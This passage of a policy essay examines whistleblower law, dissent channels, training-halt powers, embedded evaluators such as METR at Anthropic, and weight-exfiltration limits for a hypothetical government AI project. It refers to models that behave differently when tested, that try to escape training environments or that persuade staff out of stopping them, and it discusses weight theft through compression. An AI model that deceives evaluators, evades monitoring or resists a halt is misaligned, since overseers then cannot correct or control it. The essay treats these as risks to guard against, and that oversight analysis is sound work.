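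If a contractor demotes an employee for a disclosure, she can complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to order a remedy or refuse. If she has no relief after 210 days, she can sue the contractor in federal court and ask for a jury. These protections do not give her a new right to disclose classified information, so she must first check that the person she approaches has the right clearance.

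The law forbids a contractor from carrying out a reprisal that an official requests, but not one that the official orders under proper authority. This exception matters because a government customer that wants an AI system quickly has an obvious motive to ask for a critic's removal. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would protect people when a federal employee orders the reprisal. The House debated the bill on 30 November 2026 but postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

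The contractor statute doesn't protect disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities, or about anything an employee discovered while working for one. Suppose the company supplies versions of one model to the Energy Department and the NSA, with the same flaw in both. The researcher could eventually sue over a reprisal if she found the flaw in the Energy Department's version, but probably not if she found it in the NSA's.

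A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects employees of intelligence agency contractors who report similar problems to approved recipients. These are mainly inspectors general, agency heads, the director of national intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees. But the law leaves enforcement to the president and doesn't let employees bring an ordinary lawsuit over a demotion or dismissal.

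### Inside a government agency

If the researcher were a civil servant at the Energy Department, the Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her. It protects reports of any violation of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger. Most people at the department's national laboratories work for the contractors that run the labs, so the contractor rules would usually apply to them even though the government owns the sites.

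The act can protect a civil servant who talks to the press if no statute forbids the disclosure and the information is not classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut protection on overnight flights. An agency regulation had made the information confidential, but the court held that a regulation alone does not remove the act's protection.

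Classification would have removed it. She could take classified evidence to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles civil servants' complaints. The special counsel can require the agency's head to investigate and report back. She could also take classified evidence to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community had classified it and it did not reveal intelligence sources or methods. A civil servant who suffers a reprisal can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to a court, but they would largely be unable to review a reprisal against her clearance.

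The act does not cover the CIA, the NSA or other listed intelligence agencies. A president can also exempt a unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but only before the reprisal occurs. Staff on a government AI project placed inside such a unit could lose the act's protection without a vote in Congress.

Intelligence employees and contractors have had their own route to Congress since 1998. They give a complaint about an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem or violation in an intelligence activity, to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for contacting them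 securely.

Those two deadlines add up to three weeks, so the committees could receive the researcher's complaint on the day the model starts work. They might not receive it at all, because the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress obtained it only after Atkinson told the committees about it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

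| Employer | Lawful recipients | Disclosures covered | Remedy for retaliation | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer in California | Managers, state attorney general, federal authorities | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Lawsuit, with legal costs if successful | Covers few roles; high threshold for danger |
| Contractor for an ordinary agency | Responsible managers, inspectors general, Congress, contract officials, law enforcement | Substantial and specific danger; serious misconduct linked to the contract | Complaint to the inspector general, then a lawsuit | Slow; secrets only to cleared recipients; officials can order a reprisal |
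| Ordinary federal agency | Inspectors general, special counsel, Congress within limits; anyone if nothing forbids disclosure | Substantial and specific danger; any violation of law; gross mismanagement | Special counsel, merit board, then appeals court | Clearance decisions largely escape review |
| Intelligence agency or its contractor | Supervisors, inspectors general, agency heads, intelligence committees | Similar misconduct and dangers; an "urgent concern" for the formal route to Congress | Review within the executive branch | No ordinary lawsuit; policy disagreements excluded from the formal route |

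### Could staff be safer in a government project?

On paper, some staff would be better protected if they moved into government. Most American employees work at will, so a company can fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. Unless a state statute forbids it, a private employer can probably fire someone for reporting a danger that breaks no law. In an ordinary federal agency, a statute would protect the same person, who could report to any of several official recipients and appeal to a court.

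Inspectors general and congressional committees would also be able to find out more than a state prosecutor could. A California prosecutor who receives a complaint about a secret model may have no one with the clearance or expertise to read the evidence. An inspector general can send cleared investigators into the building and demand documents. Congressional committees can question the project's leaders under oath and refuse to fund the next stage. Someone who wants a dangerous project stopped, rather than publicity or compensation, might reasonably prefer telling them to telling a newspaper.

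This argument holds only if the people who receive staff disclosures are independent of the project's leaders, and recent events have weakened the argument. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

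In September 2025, while his department's inspector general was investigating him, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of the inspector general's complaints system and promised "no more anonymous complaints". The next month the White House budget office cut off funds for the council that supports inspectors general, and several offices' websites went offline for a time. *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the House passed an anti-fraud bill that many Democrats opposed, partly because they feared it would increase political influence over inspectors general. On 1 December a Senate committee was due to consider nominees to lead four inspector general offices, including those at Interior and Education, which had lost their leaders in the 2025 dismissals.

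The offices kept much of their career staff and continued to work. In December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general published a critical report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss a military strike. But an office that publishes an embarrassing report months after an event may still be too cautious to interrupt a project the president considers urgent. An inspector general who delayed the launch in the example would be challenging people who could have the inspector dismissed.

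Remedies for civil servants have also weakened. For several months in 2025, after Trump removed a member, the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that by September 2026 the administration was considering a large expansion of nondisclosure agreements at federal agencies. Such agreements cannot lawfully override whistleblower rights, but employees who are unsure of those rights may stay silent anyway.

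Congress is harder for a president to control because nobody in the executive branch can dismiss a committee chair. A committee led by the opposition might welcome a complaint about the president's AI project, but one led by the president's allies might not. Neither can easily discuss secret evidence in public to build support for a delay.

### What an official could do with the warning

Most inspectors general employ auditors, lawyers and criminal investigators, who are good at finding out whether a manager altered a test report or ignored a required review. The researcher's managers did neither. To judge her complaint, an investigator would have to decide whether the model recognised that it was being tested, whether this changed its behaviour and whether the new monitoring would catch it. AI specialists disagree about questions like these, and the people who know this model best work for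 the managers she is complaining about.

An inspector general could borrow experts from another agency, but those experts might first need clearances and access to several compartments. Wilson and colleagues think the government's shortage of technical staff makes AI companies' information advantage especially large. A new regulator might change this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals to create one in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Under the proposal they consider strongest, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

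The official's limited expertise matters less for the researcher's protection. She has to prove only that she reasonably believed the evidence showed a danger of the kind the law covers, not that the model is dangerous. A judge can assess whether her belief was reasonable from her qualifications, her test logs and her colleagues' views. So she might win damages in 2028 for a reprisal even if the official who received her warning in 2026 never worked out whether to act on it.

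### When the dangerous decision is legal

When an employee reports a violation of law, an official can compare the facts with the law and usually has the power to act. To act on a complaint about a lawful decision, the official would have to accept that one employee had judged a risk better than the people whose job was to judge it. Managers can reply that they read her memo, weighed it against the danger of falling behind a foreign rival and disagreed. If the law protected every such disagreement, employees could challenge almost any decision they disliked, and officials would have trouble finding the serious warnings.

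The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect disclosures about disagreements over lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure shows a violation, gross mismanagement or another listed wrong, such as a substantial and specific danger. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if the error is "not debatable among reasonable people". Very few policy errors about the safety of advanced AI would meet that standard. A researcher would have a better chance with the danger test, but it is harder to satisfy when the feared accident is less familiar.

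Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests loosening the contractor test to cover a reasonable belief that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Until something like that becomes law, a careful lawyer would probably tell the researcher to look for a broken rule. For example, the company may have skipped a test its contract requires, or a manager may have falsely told the agency that all reviewers agreed. OpenAI's whistleblowers did something similar in 2024 when they complained to the securities regulator about restrictive agreements. The researcher would have stronger legal protection for reporting a false statement in the safety case than for arguing that the whole case is wrong, even if correcting the statement would leave the model just as dangerous.

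## Dissent channels, power to pause and outside evaluators

The researcher who doubts her project's safety case needs someone who can check her evidence before the model starts work in three weeks. Few inspectors general or congressional committees have the expertise to do that. Hastings-Woodhouse would put people with that expertise inside the project. She asked specialists in AI safety and governance what would make a single government AI project less dangerous if the United States started one, though she does not argue for starting one.

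### One objection, step by step

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a resolution channel, which has to investigate an objection and reach a decision, whereas a reporting channel only makes sure that leaders have heard it. The resolution channel would be open to contractors as well as government employees. Contractors' access is essential if most of the researchers still work for AI companies.

Suppose the researcher uses it. She gives her test logs to a surrogate, who files the objection and speaks for her so that her managers do not learn her name. The case goes to three reviewers who are outside her chain of command and have enough expertise to read the logs. They might come from an internal audit team that looks for flaws in the project's safety methods. If they reject her objection, she can appeal.

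Her managers also need permission to go ahead. Under this design, a technical team must present its safety case to a board before it trains a large model, after the main training run, before the project uses the model internally, and whenever the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. The board must approve each step by a supermajority. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, two doubtful members could block the launch. Her managers would have to show that the model is safe, so the researcher would not have to prove that it is dangerous.

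The surrogate might protect her less than she hopes. If only four people ran the tests, her managers could guess who objected from the objection's content. The surrogate and the reviewers would also need access to her compartment, and the project's leaders may control the access list.

A more serious problem is that Hastings-Woodhouse sets no deadline for the reviewers and does not say who hears the appeal, so the board could vote before the review or appeal is finished. A rule against voting until then would fix this, but anyone could then delay a launch by filing an objection. It might be better to attach the objection to the safety case, so that board members read both before they vote. Managers could still argue that the researcher is wrong, but they could not keep her argument from the board.

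### A board that can refuse

Congress would give the board its powers by law, so a project leader who launched a model without the board's approval would be acting illegally. Oppenheimer's committee on the hydrogen bomb could only advise, and Truman overruled it. The four scientists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945 were not full members of it.

The closest model for the board's membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The department must respond to that board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five commissioners set policy for civilian reactors and make the final decision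 in licensing disputes.

Both bodies depend on presidents leaving their members alone. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, before his term ended. A president who regarded the AI project as a race against China could try to dismiss a board member who kept voting no, or nominate people who were unlikely to vote that way. Qualified members would also be hard to find, because a government project might already employ many of the people who understand its models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking in independent research groups, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

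She would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but admits the two are hard to separate. Members who think a rival is about to overtake the country may accept a weaker safety case without noticing they have lowered their standard.

### Stopping a training run

Some dangers could appear during training, when no vote is due. If a model seems to be trying to break out of its training environment, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt the run at once by contacting a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the instruction. This role would rotate, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping the run.

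The employee would then have about an hour to send a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume if nobody below it had settled the matter.

Other industries already give workers a similar power to pause work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord if they suspect a problem with quality or safety, and the line stops while colleagues deal with it. Many construction and manufacturing companies let workers stop a dangerous job. American law gives employees a narrower right. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court held that workers may refuse a task that they reasonably fear will kill or seriously injure them. That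 right does not include stopping other people's work.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy, or an employee who wanted the project to fail, could stop training and call it a safety concern. She suggests an alternative: staff may only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team must review the request within a short time. The choice between these policies depends on how quickly a model could become impossible to control. If this might take hours or minutes, a review could come too late. She concedes that nobody can rule out such a rapid loss of control in advance, and that the most cautious policy would let everyone halt a run immediately.

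A rough calculation suggests that a project could tolerate honest mistakes if the pauses were short. Suppose a project has 500 staff and each wrongly halts training once every five years. That makes 100 false alarms a year. The project would lose a little over 1 per cent of the year if each pause lasted an hour, and about 7 per cent if each lasted six hours. Both losses are smaller than the 10 per cent slowdown in research that Aschenbrenner was willing to accept to keep out Chinese spies.

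The harm from deliberate sabotage is harder to estimate, because a saboteur would choose the worst moment to halt a run. But everyone would see the halt and know who had ordered it, and the project could restart the run. A spy would usually do more damage by copying the weights quietly. The project could also combine the two versions, allowing immediate halts when there are signs that a model is escaping control and using reviewed requests for everything else. The researcher with the doubtful safety case could use a reviewed request, since her model does not start work for three weeks.

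Leaders could not ignore a pause during the first hour, because training would stop before they could argue. After that, they could resume training too easily or punish the person who stopped it. If an engineer had halted two runs over concerns that turned out to be unfounded, security officials might begin to suspect sabotage.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants urgent warnings to skip the hierarchy. Her model is CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send news of urgent threats to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI version would deliver a report of a dangerous capability to the president and the project's safety teams at the same time. Szilard's petition, by comparison, took thirteen days to get from Compton's desk to the secretary of war's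 office. But in 1979, when the most detailed public description of CRITIC appeared, only the National Security Agency could send a message to its final recipients, and a system with one gatekeeper can fail if the gatekeeper disapproves of the message.

### The record at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Most of the proposed dissent channel already exists at the NRC. The commission created its Differing Professional Opinions process in 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a study for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how it works. An employee or contractor submits an objection to a final decision, through a surrogate if they want to stay anonymous. A panel of at least three people investigates, ideally from outside the chain of command, and one of them should come from a list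 that the objector supplies. The panel and the objector first agree on a statement of the issues, so that nobody can substitute an easier question. A senior manager then decides based on the panel's report. Employees can appeal to the commission's top career official, but contractors cannot.

The process sometimes changes decisions. In 2019 the NRC clarified its rules on testing new reactor fuel after an employee appealed the rejection of his objection, and the official who heard the appeal thanked him for several important improvements. *Obstruction of Injustice*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes two panels that upheld the objectors. One found that the commission had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia nuclear plant. The other found that the commission had no justification for citing the Cooper plant in Nebraska over matters that broke no rule,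 so a good dissent channel can also catch officials who are too strict.

The NRC's process is slow, however. The agency aimed to finish a case in 120 days, but most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300. A correct answer after nine months is still useful for a reactor that may run for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model in question by then. In 2018 an internal review recommended letting the deciding manager use a smaller panel or none at all. That would speed up the process, but the panel is what makes it independent.

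From 2010 to 2018 the commission received only a little over three Differing Professional Opinions a year, compared with almost 15 objections a year through non-concurrence, a simpler procedure that lets employees object to a document they are working on before it becomes final. An AI project would probably need both procedures, because an objection to a draft safety case is much easier to act on than an objection to a decision that leaders have already defended.

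Former senior officials at several agencies told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that such low numbers might mean people feel free to disagree informally. Surveys of NRC staff suggest that fear is much of the reason. In 2016 every objector who answered a survey reported negative consequences, such as changed duties or exclusion from meetings. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that, in an earlier survey, 75 per cent of respondents who had used non-concurrence said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards. These are small groups, people with a grievance may be more likely to reply, and a complaint about a bad review does not prove retaliation. The commission took the results seriously enough to have the former manager of both processes write a 100-page study of reprisals, which Lochbaum discusses in *NRC's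 Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018).

Employees notice how colleagues who object are treated. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15 per cent of the NRC's workforce would be willing to use a Differing Professional Opinion to raise a safety concern. The group, a frequent critic of the NRC, adds that the agency has intervened at power plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation. Troy Pruett, a regional director who filed objections himself, wrote that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs".

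The engineer Lawrence Criscione believed the NRC was ignoring the danger that a dam might fail and flood a reactor downstream. In 2012 he sent an unclassified report about it to several congressional offices. The NRC's inspector general then referred him for prosecution for alleged computer fraud. The prosecutor declined, and Criscione kept his job, but the prosecutor might have had a case if the report had been classified. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) announced that an internal NRC investigation, prompted by his disclosures, had found 19 nuclear power stations inadequately protected against floods.

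### Dissent by cable

The State Department's Dissent Channel is older and requires much less of leaders. The department created it in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly to reduce leaks. Direct-hire employees can send a message about foreign policy to the secretary of state's planning staff and usually get an answer within 60 days. Nobody has to investigate, and the sender cannot appeal. William Macomber, a senior official at the time, said the right of dissent was very important but "we want to keep it in the house".

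Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, staff have sent only five to ten messages a year. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who used the channel to challenge the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, learned long afterwards that planning staff had seen merit in his message, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Many replies to other messages only restated existing policy. But a security specialist's 2017 message on vetting visa applicants supplied talking points for meetings with the National Security Council, and John Kerry, then secretary of state, met several of the people who wrote a 2016 message on Syria.

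Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found confirmed cases of retaliation but little sign that the officials responsible faced serious consequences. In 1978 a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. In the 1990s the department's inspector general found that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had punished two subordinates for using the dissent channel. She received a formal reprimand but kept her job. The inspector general did not uphold two complaints from 2014 and 2015.

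The channel's secrecy protects dissenters from exposure, but it can also protect leaders from the dissenters' arguments, which is especially relevant to a classified AI project. In 1974 the diplomat Thomas Boyatt sent a message criticising American policy on Cyprus, where a coup had led to a Turkish invasion. A House committee subpoenaed the message, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a document that mixed pieces of Boyatt's text with other material. Kissinger argued that he was protecting diplomats who had written in confidence. The public could not read the original for more than 30 years, and Boyatt later wrote that his decision not to go outside the department had "haunted" him.

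| Channel | Who could use it | Typical use | What leaders owed the objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | Direct-hire employees | 5 to 10 messages a year | A reply, usually within 60 days |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinions | Employees and contractors | About 3 cases a year | An investigation, a written decision and, for employees, an appeal |
| NRC non-concurrence | Employees working on the document | Almost 15 cases a year | A meeting, and a written evaluation on request |
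| USAID Direct Channel | Employees and contractors | A handful of messages a year | A substantive reply within 30 days |

The last of these, at the former US Agency for International Development, shows that opening a channel to contractors is not enough to get people to use it. Contractors outnumbered the agency's own employees and had less access to its leaders, but the channel was hardly used, perhaps because the agency barely publicised it.

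The Energy Department, a likely host for a government AI project, has its own Differing Professional Opinions process, which contractors can use. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found much less public information about it than about the NRC's. The department's process covers technical issues of environment, safety and health, so it is better suited to concerns about a leaking waste tank than to concerns about an AI model that behaves well only during tests. The department would probably have to widen the process before an AI researcher could rely on it.

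An NRC leader who wants to ignore an objection must overrule a panel in writing, whereas at the State Department a reply is enough. Both agencies can act before they answer the objection. Whistleblower law may not protect people who use such channels; the Office of Special Counsel told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that the question was "untested". They want Congress to write the protection into law, and Hastings-Woodhouse would extend it to contractors. However, a 2013 study for the NRC concluded that leaders' commitment probably matters more than any procedure.

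### What happened to the EPA's dissenters

In June 2025, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "Declaration of Dissent" accusing its leaders of undermining the agency's mission. More than 170 had signed when it appeared, and later press counts are several times higher. Some signed anonymously. On 3 July the EPA put about 140 signers on leave and under investigation, according to a senators' letter published by Senator Murray's office (2026). The senators wrote that the employees had clearly signed in a personal capacity.

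The EPA later suspended about 100 of them for two weeks without pay, according to union figures in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). The senators counted 20 people fired. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) put the number at around 15 and reported that the agency had supposedly chosen them for their "public-facing" roles.

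An EPA spokeswoman said that supervisors had decided each case individually and that the declaration contained misleading information (Newsday). The agency also declared "zero tolerance" for career officials who used their positions to "undermine, sabotage, and undercut" the will of the public (statement reproduced by the Society of Environmental Journalists, 2025). Six of those fired appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December, arguing that the agency had violated their right to free speech (Bloomberg Government, *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB*, 2025). Dozens of suspended employees later challenged their punishment (Government Executive, *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups*, 2026).

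Employees of other agencies signed similar letters and fared much better. PEER, a group that represents some of the fired EPA staff, reports that NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined nobody. The National Institutes of Health placed one signatory on paid leave for about six months. The Federal Emergency Management Agency kept more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months before reinstating them. All these people worked for the same government, so the difference probably depended on who ran each agency.

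The declaration was a public attack on political leaders, so it is weak evidence of how the EPA would have treated a confidential technical objection. But the case complicates Hastings-Woodhouse's worry that a saboteur might pose as a dissenter, because it shows that leaders may also describe dissenters as saboteurs, as the EPA did in its statement. If the leaders of an AI project can decide who counts as a saboteur, an honest engineer may not want to use a power to halt training.

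### Outsiders in the building

A project's leaders have less power over people who do not work for them. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies promised President Trump that they would let such people in. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

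1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

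Neither Mascellino's account of the two-page text nor *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a channel for staff objections, protection for employees who object, or a right for them to approach the evaluator or the board committee. A researcher's doubts would reach the committee only if a team or an auditor chose to report them. The accord also creates no legal duty, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

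Anthropic went further than the accord requires. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) reports these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access").

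Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Working with more organisations brings in more kinds of expertise and reduces reliance on any one of them. But the terms of each agreement matter, because a company could exclude the problem that most worries staff from an evaluator's scope, or reserve a right to delay publication. A delay of even a month could mean that a warning about a launch is published after the launch.

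METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how much an outside evaluator can disclose. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen staff interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this report, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, a broader right than the one it described in October.

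METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss, and disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check that judgement, but they know that outsiders who saw the private version of the company's report were less reassured than the company was.

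Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. That verdict seems too sweeping now that METR has published its disagreement, but Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank that ignores its examiners can face penalties, whereas METR can only publish. At present, the evaluators keep their access mainly because Anthropic would find it embarrassing to end the arrangement just after a critical report.

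### Could staff take concerns to an evaluator?

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, so an engineer there can apparently describe a worrying result to these outsiders without breaking a confidentiality agreement. That would be a change, because the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 was about whether such a conversation was a leak. With an embedded evaluator, the company has agreed in advance that staff may talk to the evaluator, at least on subjects within its scope.

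An invitation to share information with METR is not a dissent channel, because the terms Anthropic has described don't oblige METR to investigate an employee's complaint, answer it or keep the employee's name secret. METR's staff use Anthropic-issued laptops, so an employee who wanted to stay anonymous would be wise to talk to them in person. California's AI whistleblower law does not obviously cover a report made only to a visiting evaluator, so a careful employee would also tell the attorney general or a responsible manager.

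A company could easily close these gaps. It could require evaluators to hear staff in confidence and to publish how many safety objections they received and how many the company had answered. It could also let evaluators take an unanswered objection to the board committee that the White House accord calls for. For the researcher with three weeks left, that committee might be the only body with both the authority to delay the launch and some independence from her managers.

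### Evaluators on a classified project

Anthropic's promises to METR would not bind the government. If a developer's core research became classified, evaluators would need citizenship, a sponsoring agency, clearances and access to the relevant compartments. An agency could end their work by withdrawing its sponsorship, their clearances or their access, and courts would rarely examine its reasons. Officials, rather than Anthropic, would decide what to redact, but METR's right to criticise redactions comes from its agreement with Anthropic. The evaluators might also have to submit their reports, and perhaps anything else they wrote on the subject, for review before publication.

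Cleared evaluators could still be useful inside the project. They could advise the board, question a safety case and hear from staff who were forbidden to speak to anyone else. But the public would no longer get a plain statement that outsiders had examined the evidence and disagreed with the people in charge, unless someone had a legal duty to release it.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's experts inspect secret weapons plants. The law requires the board to publish its recommendations, except for classified details, and the energy secretary to answer them publicly. The secretary can reject a recommendation, but people outside the department still learn that the board made it. An AI evaluator with the same legal standing would not depend on the goodwill of the project it was evaluating, but Congress would have to pass the law before the project's leaders had a reason to oppose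 it.

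## Protecting weights without silencing talk about risk

Outside evaluators, dissent boards and cleared inspectors all give a few more people access to secret information. A project could also keep fewer secrets, which would let staff speak more freely. Foreign spies mostly want the model and the methods for building it, so a project might guard those closely and still let people discuss what the model can do and whether it is safe. Whether this would work depends largely on how much of the security the project can automate.

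### Four kinds of secret

A project may want to hide its weights, its algorithmic secrets, its models' capabilities and its staff's safety concerns.

| What the project hides | What an adversary gains | Controls that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model to run, adapt or strip of its safeguards | Isolated servers, limits on outgoing data, two-person access, searches at the door |
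| Algorithmic secrets | Better models for as long as the method stays ahead, given enough computing power and skilled staff | Vetting, compartments, limits on conversation, travel and publication |
| Capabilities | An idea of how far ahead the project is and what is worth stealing | Secret test results, late announcements, confidentiality agreements |
| Safety concerns | Often very little, unless the concern describes a method or a flaw that someone could exploit | Confidentiality agreements, publication review, fear of dismissal |

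Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief a working model at once, a stolen training method takes computing power, data and engineers to use, but the thief can use it in every later model. For this reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods are worth more than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Other methods are worth stealing for only a few weeks, until competitors discover them independently, so a lifelong duty of secrecy would far outlast their value.

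A rival gains less from knowing what a model can do than from knowing how to build it, but engineers who learn that something is possible have a better idea where to look. Governments keep this kind of secret too. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but was not releasing it publicly.

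Employees can raise safety concerns while revealing almost no useful secrets. In November 2026, at least 24 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that researchers could not control the companies' most advanced models. Some added that executives did not grasp the size of the risk, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could not have used these statements to build or steal anything, but outsiders could not check them either.

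### Three years or ten seconds

Suppose a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters, and each takes up one byte. The whole file is 1 terabyte. A detailed safety complaint with some test results might be 100 kilobytes. Suppose also that the only link out of the building carries 10 kilobytes a second.

- Weights: 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes a second = 100 million seconds, or about three years and two months.
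- Complaint: 100,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes a second = 10 seconds.

A security team can stop model weights from leaving just by limiting the number of bytes that go out, whatever they contain, but it would have to read what people write to stop a complaint.

Thiergart and colleagues build their draft SL5 Standard partly on this difference in size. The draft requires a network with no outside connections. Within that network, isolated groups of machines called "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models, and each enclave sits in a single facility. Any work that needs the weights themselves happens there, including training the model, running it and studying its internal workings. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so a thief who evaded every monitor would still need a long time to copy the weights out. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. The draft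 does not set the rate limit, because it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the company is defending against.

Anthropic already uses a preliminary version of limits on data leaving the systems that hold its model weights. It announced them when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, along with more than 100 other security controls. These controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other attackers without state backing. The company expects eventually to set the data limits so low that it would probably detect a theft before the copying finished.

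The three-year figure is optimistic, because a thief can shrink the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes compressing weights more than 16-fold with little loss of quality. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can spend time and money unpacking the file after stealing it. A 16-fold reduction would cut the wait in the example to about 72 days, though a file that uses only one byte per parameter may not shrink that much. The company could lower the limit in response, but it would then get less use out of its own model.

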